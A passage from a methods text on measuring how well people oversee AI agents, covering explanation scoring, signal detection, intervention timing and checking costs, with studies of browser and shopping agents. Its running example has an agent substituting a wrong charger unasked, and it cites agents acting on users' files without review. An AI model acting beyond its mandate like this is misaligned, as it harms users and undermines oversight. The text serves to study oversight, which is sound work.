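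*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) draws a similar distinction for coding agents. It assesses whether developers can give a coherent account of how they worked, and separately checks their explanation of the solution against the code they committed. A developer can clearly explain how she worked with the agent and still be wrong about what the program does.

Two people should score the explanations independently, without knowing which interface each participant used. Their percentage agreement can mislead when most explanations fall into one category. Suppose two raters each find that 10 of 100 explanations name the error, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give them 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible: (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. This is mediocre, so the raters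 should clarify the scoring scheme before they continue. Some participants may also understand what the agent did but explain it badly, so it is worth following the free explanation with a short question such as "Was there anything wrong with it?"

### A follow-up task

A follow-up task tests whether the participant can use what she understood. In the charger study, the researcher could ask her to write an instruction for buying a second charger for a colleague. If she understands that the agent replaces sold-out items on its own, she will add something like "if it is sold out, stop and ask me". If she thinks the purchase went well, she will probably reuse the old instruction.

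Wu and colleagues gave each participant a task closely related to the one they had just reviewed, such as screening the same candidates for a different job. Participants succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions (74 per cent) when they could adapt the workflow graph, and in 13 of 23 (57 per cent) when they wrote a new prompt with the old one at hand. The difference was not significant. If the sessions were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 10 percentage points worse with the graph to 44 points better, so the study does not establish whether the graph helped.

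The two groups also worked with different tools, so someone may have understood the run but failed because she did not know how to edit a graph. Five participants without workflow experience mentioned the effort of learning to use the graph. A fairer test of comprehension would remove it after the review and have everyone write a prompt. A follow-up task also takes time (five to six minutes each in this study), and people with good general skills can succeed without having understood the earlier run. The task works best alongside a verdict, at the end of the session, where it cannot influence the other answers.

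### Three studies of a browser agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relied mainly on verdicts. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm, and improved the display of the agent's work from one study to the next. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

In the first, participants used the live agent with its full trace and missed small errors with large effects. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In one pizza order, the log listed three items while the basket contained two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. A clearer trace would not have been enough in her case, because she had already noticed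 the problem.

The second study tested three designs for summarizing a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short text about the result, with links to screenshots as evidence. The specification was a checklist of what had to be true for the result to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could also view the full trace with each design. They judged whether each result was correct, with "insufficient information" as a third option, and afterwards ranked the designs.

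| Design | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time on wrong results | Mean rank for preference (1 is best) | Mean rank for help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full trace alone | not tested | not tested | not tested | 3.00 | 2.00 |

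Among the three summaries, people preferred the ones they had caught more errors with. They liked the full trace least but ranked it best for checking. Opinions varied widely, and every design was someone's overall favorite and someone else's least favorite.

The accuracy figures are uncertain because they come from only 23 judgements per design, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct. Even if all judgements were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would run from 22 to 59 per cent for the flowchart and from 45 to 81 per cent for the specification. Each design was also tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong results, so one design may have ranked higher because its pair was easier. Participants took the longest with the specification and went back to the full trace more often than with the other two designs.

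The final interface combined the checklist with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking a requirement took users to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the existing trace. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table gives differences in units of the typical spread between answers, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

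| Measure | Existing trace | New interface | Standardised difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all runs | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all runs | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when users correctly rejected a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all runs | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when users accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

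The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give for each combination of result and answer imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each interface. The entire gain in accuracy, four percentage points, arose because participants rejected two correct results with the existing trace and none with the new interface.

Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, although the interval for that difference includes zero. Participants who were wrong were more confident with the new interface, and this is the only result whose interval excludes zero. It barely does so, and the result rests on 11 judgements per interface and was one of several comparisons, so a larger study is needed to confirm it. With the new interface, people who accepted a wrong result were also more confident on average than people who caught one (4.82 against 4.23). If the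 rise in confidence is real, it matters for oversight, because a user who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to keep checking.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

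### Why a reasonable process led people to accept wrong answers

In the second study, half of the participants said they accepted a wrong result because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Participants were often right about the process. The agent had opened a suitable page on a suitable website, and the error lay in what it read or failed to read there.

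An outline of the charger purchase has the same weakness. "Search the shop, open the product page, add to basket, pay" describes buying a 65-watt charger just as well as buying a 45-watt one. Flawed and sound runs look alike at this level, so a sensible outline is hardly any evidence that the result is correct. Users still treat it as evidence, perhaps because a colleague who approaches a task sensibly usually gets it right. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a number that a person would read correctly.

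This fits the flowchart's low score, since the flowchart showed the process most prominently, but the unbalanced tasks make that comparison uncertain. Looking at the process did help one participant, who found an error by noticing that the agent had not checked whether a reviewer mentioned having a child. An outline could expose a missing step like this one, but it helps little when the agent carries out a step wrongly.

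Visible evidence had a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong result because the display contained the kind of information they would have looked for, and they didn't check what it implied. Others checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks in the final interface may have contributed to the false confidence, since they followed the agent's account even where it was wrong.

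A researcher can measure this tendency by asking users for their reasons and counting how many refer to the general approach and how many to a specific fact. If most people who accept the charger purchase say that the agent "went to the right shop and found a charger", the trace probably draws their attention to the wrong level of detail.

### Telling good runs from bad ones: signal detection

An interface can lead users to catch more errors either by making flawed runs easier to tell apart from sound ones or by making users more suspicious of every run. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual accuracy and reliance scores do not reveal this second effect, a shift in how much evidence people demand. Signal detection analysis measures the two effects separately.

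A user who flags a flawed run scores a hit, and one who flags a sound run raises a false alarm. H is the share of flawed runs that she flags and F the share of sound runs that she flags. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two numbers then describe her judgements:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The formulas assume that each run gives the user an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions vary, but flawed runs look worse on average. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average impressions of flawed and sound runs, measured in units of the spread. It is zero if she can't tell them apart. The criterion c is the point above which she objects. It is positive if she is reluctant to object and negative if she objects readily. The formulas also assume that impressions of both kinds of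 run follow normal curves with the same spread.

Suppose users judge 20 flawed and 20 sound charger purchases with each of two invented interfaces.

| | Flawed runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Interface B | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.29 | −0.39 |

For interface A, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = 0.39 + 1.28 = 1.67 and c = −(0.39 − 1.28)/2 ≈ 0.45. For interface B, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.29 and c is about −0.39.

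Users of B catch more errors because they object more readily, but they are worse at telling sound runs from flawed ones. If users of A became equally ready to object, the model predicts that they would catch about 18 of the 20 flawed runs and wrongly flag about 7 of the 20 sound ones, which is better than B on both counts. A designer might achieve this just by telling users to stop the agent when in doubt. Improving B is harder, because its users need information that the screen does not show clearly.

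Until someone changes the instruction, though, B prevents more wrong purchases. The rarer errors are, the more sound purchases its users stop for each extra error they catch. If 20 out of 1,000 purchases are flawed, then at the rates in the table, users of A would catch 13 of the flawed purchases and stop 98 sound ones. Users of B would catch 17 and stop 392, which is four more errors caught and 294 more sound purchases stopped.

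A low d′ can have different causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring as a signal detection task, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the person can detect them. Users of B may never see the wattage, or they may see it but not notice that it is wrong. Asking users for an explanation in their own words can help tell these cases apart.

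The calculation requires runs in which the agent made no error. Wu and colleagues used only failed runs, so their 65 and 30 per cent are hit rates without matching false-alarm rates. In principle, the workflow graph could have produced the whole gain by making people more suspicious. It probably did more than that, because the gain was largest where the graph displayed the error, and 70 per cent of participants who identified such an error said the graph had helped them notice it.

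It also needs many runs. In the invented example, d′ differs by 0.38 between the interfaces. With 20 flawed and 20 sound runs per interface and independent judgements, the 95 per cent interval for that difference is about −0.9 to 1.7. A study would need about 470 flawed and 470 sound runs per interface to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

Small samples can also produce rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged runs and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. Applied to the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, it gives a d′ of about 1.4 for the existing trace and 2.2 for the new interface. That large difference comes entirely from the two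 correct results that people rejected with the existing trace. The correction is even less reliable for one person. Someone who judges two flawed and two sound runs perfectly gets a d′ of 1.93, which depends more on the correction than on her ability. With so few runs per person, it is better to fit one model to everyone's answers.

Readers have to check what each study treats as the signal before comparing values of c. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where language models act as the overseers, the signal is a flawed recommendation, so a negative c means a readiness to reject. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means a tendency to accept the AI's recommendations.

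The researcher also has to decide in advance how to treat "not sure" answers. The study of AI teammates excluded them from the signal detection analysis and reported them separately. When an agent is about to pay, it may make more sense to ask participants what they would do next, and to count "not sure" as a flag if they would pause the purchase.

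## Measuring whether users intervene in time

To find out whether users intervene in time, a researcher has to log when each event in the run happens and compare the time of the user's action with the last moment when it could still have prevented the harm. A user might recognise that the agent has chosen the wrong charger and be able to explain why, but press stop two seconds after the agent has paid. She would pass a comprehension test but still have a charger she can't use or return.

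### Five moments to log

| Moment | Symbol | Where the researcher finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the error | t_made | The agent's action log |
| The error becomes visible | t_visible | A recording of the user's screen |
| The user reacts | t_react | The log of clicks and typed messages |
| The intervention takes effect | t_effect | The agent's action log |
| The last reversible moment | t_last | The script of the run, or the shop's records |

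Detection latency is t_react − t_visible, the time the user takes to react once she could have seen the error. The intervention margin is t_last − t_effect, the time left when her action takes effect. It is negative if she was too late. The two are connected:

margin = (t_last − t_visible) − (t_react − t_visible) − (t_effect − t_react)

The margin is the window in which the error is visible and reversible, minus the detection latency and the delay before the control works. A designer can widen the window by showing the wattage earlier, shorten the latency by making the wattage easier to notice, or shorten the delay by making the agent stop at once. A study that logs all five moments can show which of these changes would help most.

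An error becomes visible when a user who looked at the display could recognise it. If the wattage appears only in a collapsed panel, the researcher should log when the panel became available and whether the user opened it. Comparing latencies alone can mislead when two interfaces reveal the error at different times. Suppose the agent pays at 120 seconds, one interface shows the wattage at 70 seconds, and another shows it at 95. If users of both react after 20 seconds, their latencies are identical, but the first group reacts 30 seconds before the payment and the second reacts five seconds before it.

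Users' reactions are harder to time. A user who suspects an error may scroll back or open the product page before she presses stop, so the time until she presses it includes the time she spent checking. But people also scroll for other reasons, so the first intervention is the safer main measure and the first checking action is a useful second one. Asking participants to press a key whenever something looks wrong would be more exact, but it would also remind them to look for errors. A stop that comes before the error is visible can't be a reaction to it and should be counted separately.

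The log must also show when the agent stopped, because some agents finish their current action first, and a typed "not that one" may wait in a queue until the next step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, by Chen and colleagues, recommends interrupt, pause and takeover controls so that the user's correction takes effect before the environment changes too much. A pause button does not achieve this if the current payment still goes through.

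Pausing the agent gives a user more time to intervene but does not itself correct an error. If she pauses it at 110 seconds, reads for half a minute and then cancels, she has acted in time, because the pause delayed the payment. If she lets the agent continue instead, the pause has not prevented anything. Researchers therefore have to check the final state of the task, as well as when the user acted, before they count an error as corrected.

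In a scripted run, the researcher knows the last reversible moment in advance. With a live agent, the deadline is the moment it pays, so if a user stops the purchase at 95 seconds, the researcher doesn't see when the deadline would have been. To find out, the researcher can save the state of the run when the user stops it and let a copy continue in a test shop.

Restoring a system's state can leave outside consequences in place, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent runs, lists unrecovered effects as a measure alongside detection delay. Cancelling an order may return the money, but the shop still has the user's address. The deadline for intervening can therefore be earlier for personal data than for the payment.

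Reviewing a finished run can have a deadline too. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) treat post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as key oversight practices. If the user can return the charger within 30 days, the researcher would measure the latency of a post-hoc audit in hours.

Counting the margin in steps, meaning the number of actions the agent had left before payment, also helps because a slow website gives the user more seconds without any improvement in the interface. Steps are a coarse unit for short runs, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran at most ten steps before a human intervened.

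A user can have a long latency even when she is paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Suppose the trace gains a line every four seconds and a user needs six seconds to read one. She falls two seconds further behind with each line, and by the twentieth she is about 40 seconds late. If the window for intervening is 50 seconds, she has used most of it even though she has been reading diligently. A log of her scroll position would show this backlog, and a shorter trace might help her more than a louder warning.

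### Ten users and one deadline

Suppose ten users watch the agent buy the 45-watt charger. The wattage becomes visible at 70 seconds, and the agent pays at 120 seconds. Eight users press stop and two never do. For now, assume the stop button works instantly.

| User | Presses stop at | Detection latency | Intervention margin | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 s | 15 s | 35 s | Yes |
| 2 | 95 s | 25 s | 25 s | Yes |
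| 3 | 100 s | 30 s | 20 s | Yes |
| 4 | 110 s | 40 s | 10 s | Yes |
| 5 | 118 s | 48 s | 2 s | Yes |
| 6 | 125 s | 55 s | −5 s | No |
| 7 | 140 s | 70 s | −20 s | No |
| 8 | 150 s | 80 s | −30 s | No |
| 9 and 10 | Never | None | None | No |

Only five of the ten users stopped the purchase in time. Three pressed stop too late, and two did not press it. The eight who pressed stop took 45 seconds on average, almost five seconds less than the 50-second window, so a report that gave only this average would suggest that users can stop the purchase in time. The early users' times offset those of the three late users, and the average excludes the two who did not press stop.

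The main result should therefore be the share of runs with the agent's mistake in which the user corrected it in time, counting runs where the user did nothing. Here that share is 50 per cent, but with only ten users the 95 per cent interval runs from about 24 to 76 per cent.

A small delay in the control can change this figure. If the agent needs three seconds to stop, user 5's intervention takes effect at 121 seconds, one second after the payment. The share then falls to 40 per cent, even though every user behaved as before.

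An interface can also have a much faster average stopping time but a worse outcome. Suppose only three of ten users of a second interface press stop, after 10, 12 and 14 seconds. Their average of 12 seconds is almost four times as fast as the first group's 45, but seven of the ten users end up with the wrong charger. Perhaps the error is easy to spot, but only for people who happen to be looking.

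Faster intervention prevents more harm only if it lets more users act before the deadline. Cutting every latency in the table by ten seconds would help only user 6 act in time. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants saved 40 seconds, which reduced their work but prevented no harm because they were reviewing finished runs.

### Keeping users who never intervene in the analysis

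Users 9 and 10 have no detection latency, so a researcher has to leave them out of an average. But if the recording ended at 180 seconds, their runs still show that both went at least 110 seconds without reacting. Statisticians call such an observation censored, which means the event had not happened by the time the observation ended.

Discarding censored users makes the result depend on when the researcher stops recording. If the recording had ended at the payment, users 6, 7 and 8 would also have had no recorded latency. The average among the remaining five would be 32 seconds instead of 45, so users would appear faster.

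The Kaplan-Meier curve is the standard way to include everyone. It estimates S(t), the share of users who have still not intervened t seconds after the error became visible:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t at which someone intervened

Here dᵢ is the number of users who intervene at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number who, just before tᵢ, were still under observation and had not intervened. In the example, nobody leaves before the payment, so the curve drops by 0.1 with each intervention and is at 0.5 when the agent pays, the same result as counting five out of ten.

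The method is useful when researchers lose some participants early. For example, if user 9's internet connection failed 20 seconds after the error became visible, researchers wouldn't know whether she would have stopped the purchase.

| Seconds since the error became visible | Users still under observation | What happens | Share who have not intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | One user intervenes | 0.90 |
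| 20 | 9 | User 9's connection fails | 0.90 |
| 25 | 8 | One user intervenes | 0.79 |
| 30 | 7 | One user intervenes | 0.68 |
| 40 | 6 | One user intervenes | 0.56 |
| 48 | 5 | One user intervenes | 0.45 |

An estimated 55 per cent of users would have intervened by the time of payment. Counting user 9 as a failure would give 50 per cent, and leaving her out would give 56 per cent. The curve uses the 20 seconds she watched and assumes she would then have behaved like the others who were still watching.

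This assumption is reasonable for a failed connection but not for every early exit. If user 9 closed the window because she thought the purchase was going well, she had decided not to intervene and should be counted that way. Treating her as censored would assume she might still have intervened. The researcher needs to record why each participant left and should write down how to count each reason before looking at the results.

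The whole curve is worth publishing because other products have different deadlines. Three of these ten users would have intervened in time if the agent had paid at 105 seconds, and eight if it had paid at 160 seconds. These are only rough projections, since people who know they have more time may react more slowly.

Researchers often compare two interfaces with the log-rank test, which uses the whole length of both such curves. For the charger, this includes interventions after the payment, which no longer help. An interface that turned many very late stops into slightly late ones could do well on the test without saving anyone's money. When a purchase has a firm deadline, the comparison should use the share of users who intervened by then.

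None of this explains why two users did nothing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes overseers' ability to act, which depends on their authority, skills, willingness and understanding of the situation, from whether a workable intervention is available at that moment. User 9 may have missed the wattage, while user 10 may have seen it but been unable to find the stop button. A few comprehension questions after the run would show which explanation applies to each user. If user 10 knew about the error, more training in spotting errors would not have helped her.

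### Needless interventions on sound runs

A user who stops every purchase at 71 seconds has a perfect record of timely corrections, so the researcher also needs to measure how often users intervene in runs where the agent made no mistake. This is the false-alarm rate from signal detection, applied to users' actions instead of their verdicts.

A needless intervention can briefly delay a task or end it. Suppose the same ten users each watch one correct purchase, and three of them stop the agent. Two check the wattage and let the agent continue after 20 seconds, while the third cancels the order. The rate of needless interventions is 30 per cent, but only one purchase in ten is lost. A report should give both numbers, because an interface that leads users to make a quick check is far less of a nuisance than one that leads them to give up.

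*ReplayRCA* (2026) measures these consequences for AI models that supervise other AI agents. One supervisor, GPT-6 Luna, intervened needlessly in 8 of 25 runs that were succeeding, while the others rarely did. These interventions changed the results by only 0 to 0.8 points. In most cases, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an e-mail, as the agent would have done itself, and the agent still completed the task. The supervisors differed mainly in how much they disrupted the agent's work by interrupting it. These results provide little evidence about people, who may lose their train of thought or their trust in the agent when they stop it for no reason. But measuring how each intervention changes the outcome is just as useful with human overseers.

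The choice of successful runs also affects the measured rate of false alarms. In *ReplayRCA*, supervisors raised false alarms on 8 per cent of successes by weaker agents, compared with 18 per cent of successes by an agent based on the Qwen model. A researcher who used only one agent's successes could therefore make the same supervisor seem more or less prone to false alarms.

Runs in which the agent buys the right charger also help to interpret the timely stops. The charger would appear on the screen at 70 seconds in these runs too, so the researcher can count how many people press stop in the following 50 seconds. If one in ten does, perhaps one of the five timely stops in the faulty runs was also due to general wariness rather than the wattage.

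Researchers who study how people and web agents share work use other measures that are easy to mistake for measures of timeliness. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) computes

- intervention frequency, or how often a user intervenes relative to the total number of actions,
- intervention intensity, the ratio of human steps to agent steps,
- normalised position, which locates the human actions within the run, and
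- handback rate, which captures whether control returns to the agent afterwards.

These describe styles of collaboration well, but a user who takes control 70 per cent of the way through a run may be early or late, depending on when the payment happens. The paper also defines an intervention as a series of steps in which the human takes actions, so a pause in which the user only reads would probably not count. A study of timeliness should log such pauses, since they can keep the purchase reversible.

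### Exposure and correction

All of these measures start once the agent has made a mistake. An oversight method can also prevent harm by making mistakes less frequent, and the most direct evidence so far suggests that this is easier than getting users to intervene after a mistake.

In the live web study *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues tested four strategies with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the user and agent divide the work (delegation structure) and how closely the user is involved (engagement level). Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong gain in successful interventions.

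Planning may do more to help users correct an agent than this suggests, because the errors left after planning may be harder to correct. An invented example with 100 runs per strategy shows how much this can distort a comparison of correction rates. In it, users correct 80 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones, whichever strategy they use.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
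|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a plan | 30, of which users correct 24 | 20, of which users correct 4 | 50 | 28 (56%) | 22 |
| With a plan | 5, of which users correct 4 | 20, of which users correct 4 | 25 | 8 (32%) | 17 |

Reviewing the plan removes most of the obvious errors before the run begins. The remaining errors are mostly subtle, so the correction rate drops from 56 to 32 per cent, although users still catch each kind of error at the same rate. Anyone who ranked the strategies by correction rate would therefore reject plan review, even though it leaves fewer errors uncorrected.

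The share of all runs that end with an uncorrected error avoids this problem:

uncorrected share = exposure rate × (1 − correction rate)

This gives 0.50 × 0.44 = 0.22 without a plan and 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17 with one. If the researcher assigned strategies at random, this comparison is fair because it includes every run, not just those that went wrong. These figures should appear beside the share of tasks completed correctly, since an agent that does nothing also leaves no errors.

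Researchers cannot tell from the uncorrected share whether users became better at correcting the agent. They can check by comparing errors of the same kind, which in the example would show 80 and 20 per cent under both strategies. But they have to know which features make an error hard to catch, and errors that look alike in the analysis may still differ in ways that matter to users.

If the researcher does not know what makes errors hard to correct, the data may reveal little about whether planning helps users correct them. Suppose that planning never causes new errors. Then the 25 errors that remain with a plan correspond to 25 of the 50 that occurred without one. Users without a plan corrected 28 errors and missed 22. If the corresponding 25 include all 22 misses, those users corrected only three of them, or 12 per cent. If the 25 include none of the misses, those users corrected 100 per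 cent. Users with a plan corrected 32 per cent, so planning could have made users much better or much worse at correcting comparable errors.

A better experiment gives every participant the same error after the planning stage. The wrong charger works well here because reviewing the plan cannot remove the mistake, so every participant encounters it. Any difference in timely corrections must then come from how the strategy affects the user. For example, a user may notice the substitution sooner because she approved a plan that named a 65-watt charger.

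Chance could also contribute to the pattern Chen and colleagues found, because halving the number of exposures makes the uncertainty in the correction rate about 1.4 times as large. With 48 people spread over four strategies, the study could easily miss a moderate improvement. The finding about exposure avoids the selection problem because the rate of problematic actions covers all runs, including those without any.

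In their qualitative findings, whether participants intervened depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether they recognised that a risky moment required their judgement. A user watching the charger purchase has a stop button throughout, but she may have no sign that the change from 65 to 45 watts is a decision for her to make. A researcher could test this by marking the substitution in the trace for half the participants and giving everyone the same controls. If the mark raises the share of timely corrections, the problem was that users didn't recognise the decision as theirs, and more buttons would not have fixed it.

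### What people vetoed on deceptive websites

Users sometimes have to protect an agent from the website it is visiting. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* studied this using 16 mock shopping, social media and video websites, each with one deceptive design, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, doing the other eight. The researchers did not mention deceptive designs beforehand. Participants could pause the recording, as if the agent had asked for confirmation. Letting it play on counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

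The paper reports how often participants avoided each design. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs on its own and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which the table lists separately.

| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
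| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised as unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% |

Average avoidance across the 16 designs rose from 72 to about 85 per cent. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but the rates it lists are higher in ten, equal in four and lower in two. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person shifts a rate by about nine percentage points. Even the largest gain, from 33 to 80 per cent, gives p ≈ 0.04 in an exact test, before any correction for comparing 16 designs.

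If Operator behaved in the recordings as it had in the earlier phase, overseers had nothing to catch on 11 of the websites, and their 98 per cent avoidance rate would be mostly due to the agent. On the five websites where the user's decision was needed, overseers avoided the deception 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. This is an improvement, but nearly half of the deceptions on these websites still succeeded with a person watching.

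Participants also often escaped a deceptive design without identifying it, because they vetoed the task whenever the agent surprised them. Every website contained a deceptive design, so the study can't show how often participants would have vetoed a harmless task for the same reason.

When participants watched the agent, their attention narrowed to the path it had chosen. Four looked only at the product it selected and overlooked manipulative claims about other products, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then revisited the website and realised they might be too small. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had chosen something, since the display showed its actions but not its reasons. This guessing took attention away from the website.

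When asked, participants said they had not noticed a deceptive design in 66 per cent of the tasks they oversaw and 59 per cent of those they did alone. This is weaker evidence of narrowed attention than the interviews provide. With 176 tasks in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about −3 to 17 percentage points, even if all answers were independent. The agent may also have moved past some of the designs before anyone could see them.

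The study reports avoidance rates but not reaction times, which would show how close participants came to missing the deadline. Reaction times would be easy to add with recordings, because the researcher knows when the ticked box appears in each one and when the agent submits the form. Logging when each participant skips would therefore give the intervention margin. It would also distinguish a participant who skipped while the box was still on the screen from one who skipped after the agent had shared her data. Time spent with the video paused would need to be recorded separately, because a real agent that had not asked for confirmation would have kept going.

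## Measuring what checking costs and deciding when to ask

A user who watches every second of the charger purchase has the best chance of stopping it, but in those two minutes she could have bought the charger herself. An agent is worth using only if overseeing it takes less effort than doing the task. Researchers therefore need to measure the time and effort users spend checking, as well as the mistakes they catch. A designer needs both measurements to decide when the agent should stop and ask.

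### Which costs to record

| Cost | What to record | What a simple log misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Time from opening the trace or checkpoint to a decision | Time spent watching without clicking |
| Diagnosis | Time from noticing a problem to finding the wrong step | Searches that the user gives up |
| Correction | Time spent instructing the agent or fixing the result by hand | Repeated instructions after a misunderstanding |
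| Redone work | The agent's running time and fees for repeated steps | Whether the user could do something else meanwhile |
| Mental workload | A questionnaire after each interface | Whether the effort was useful |
| Resuming one's own task | Time from the end of the check to the next action in that task | Slower or worse work after the return |

Watching is the hardest of these to time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports that on a set of standard web tasks, the agent acted for 93.1 seconds on average and the user for 23.9. But it also notes that users had to keep monitoring the agent so they could step in. They therefore spent between 24 and 117 seconds per task, depending on how closely they watched, and the log of actions gives only the lower figure.

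Counting the agent's questions is also too crude. "Pay 38 dollars?" takes two seconds to answer, while "Is 45 watts enough?" may send the user to look for the label on her old charger. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore compares agents both at an equal number of questions and at an equal burden on the user, and collects people's own judgements of that burden. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* records total intervention time as well as the number of prompts.

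A question can distract the user even if she never answers it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns one penalty for notifying the user and another for the time she needs to respond, so a question that the agent withdraws in time incurs only the first. If each notification takes away 20 seconds of concentration and each answer takes 15 seconds, then ten questions with eight answers take 10 × 20 + 8 × 15 = 320 seconds. The model also penalizes delay, more heavily for urgent tasks, because waiting for an answer holds up the work.

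Lost concentration matters if the user is doing something else. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on a display for voice conversations, summarises earlier research which found that people often take many minutes to return to a task after an alert, because their memory of what they were trying to do fades while they attend to something else. Cues in their surroundings and a warning before the interruption help them to remember. In the charger study, the researcher could time the gap between the end of a check and the next e-mail the participant sorts, and subtract the participant's usual gap between e-mails. That would still miss part of the effect, since people tend to complete interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort.

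Agents complicate this because users have to keep both the agent's task and their own in mind. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which felt like wasted time, and eleven said they switched to other work. Someone who switches still has to keep track of the run, since the agent may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. One participant who watched for the end of runs still reported missing it "all the time."

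The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the usual questionnaire for mental workload. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and researchers often average the six scales. It has the weaknesses of any self-report, but timing a check doesn't show how tiring it was. The separate scales are more useful than the average. A user who works out whether 45 watts is enough may report high mental demand but little frustration, and a designer should not try to remove that effort.

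Pu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Sidecar, a side chat that points out an agent's decisions while the agent is still running. Their 16 participants felt less distracted with it and spent less time away from the task, but their perceived workload rose. They welcomed the extra thinking about the task but disliked the effort of interpreting the suggestions, especially suggestions about steps too far ahead. A single workload score would have combined these two kinds of effort.

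Researchers can collect most of these measures in one session. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or refuse 12 actions proposed by an agent. The study measured comprehension, decision time, workload and how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Two of the interfaces presented the same facts, one in chronological order and the other grouped by the actions' combined consequences. If decisions take longer with one of these two, the amount of information cannot be the reason.

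### Fatigue from repeated approval

The burden and value of a check also depend on how many came before it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 participants about their habits before its study of a permission system. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, which partly overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so more patience would not have helped those users much.

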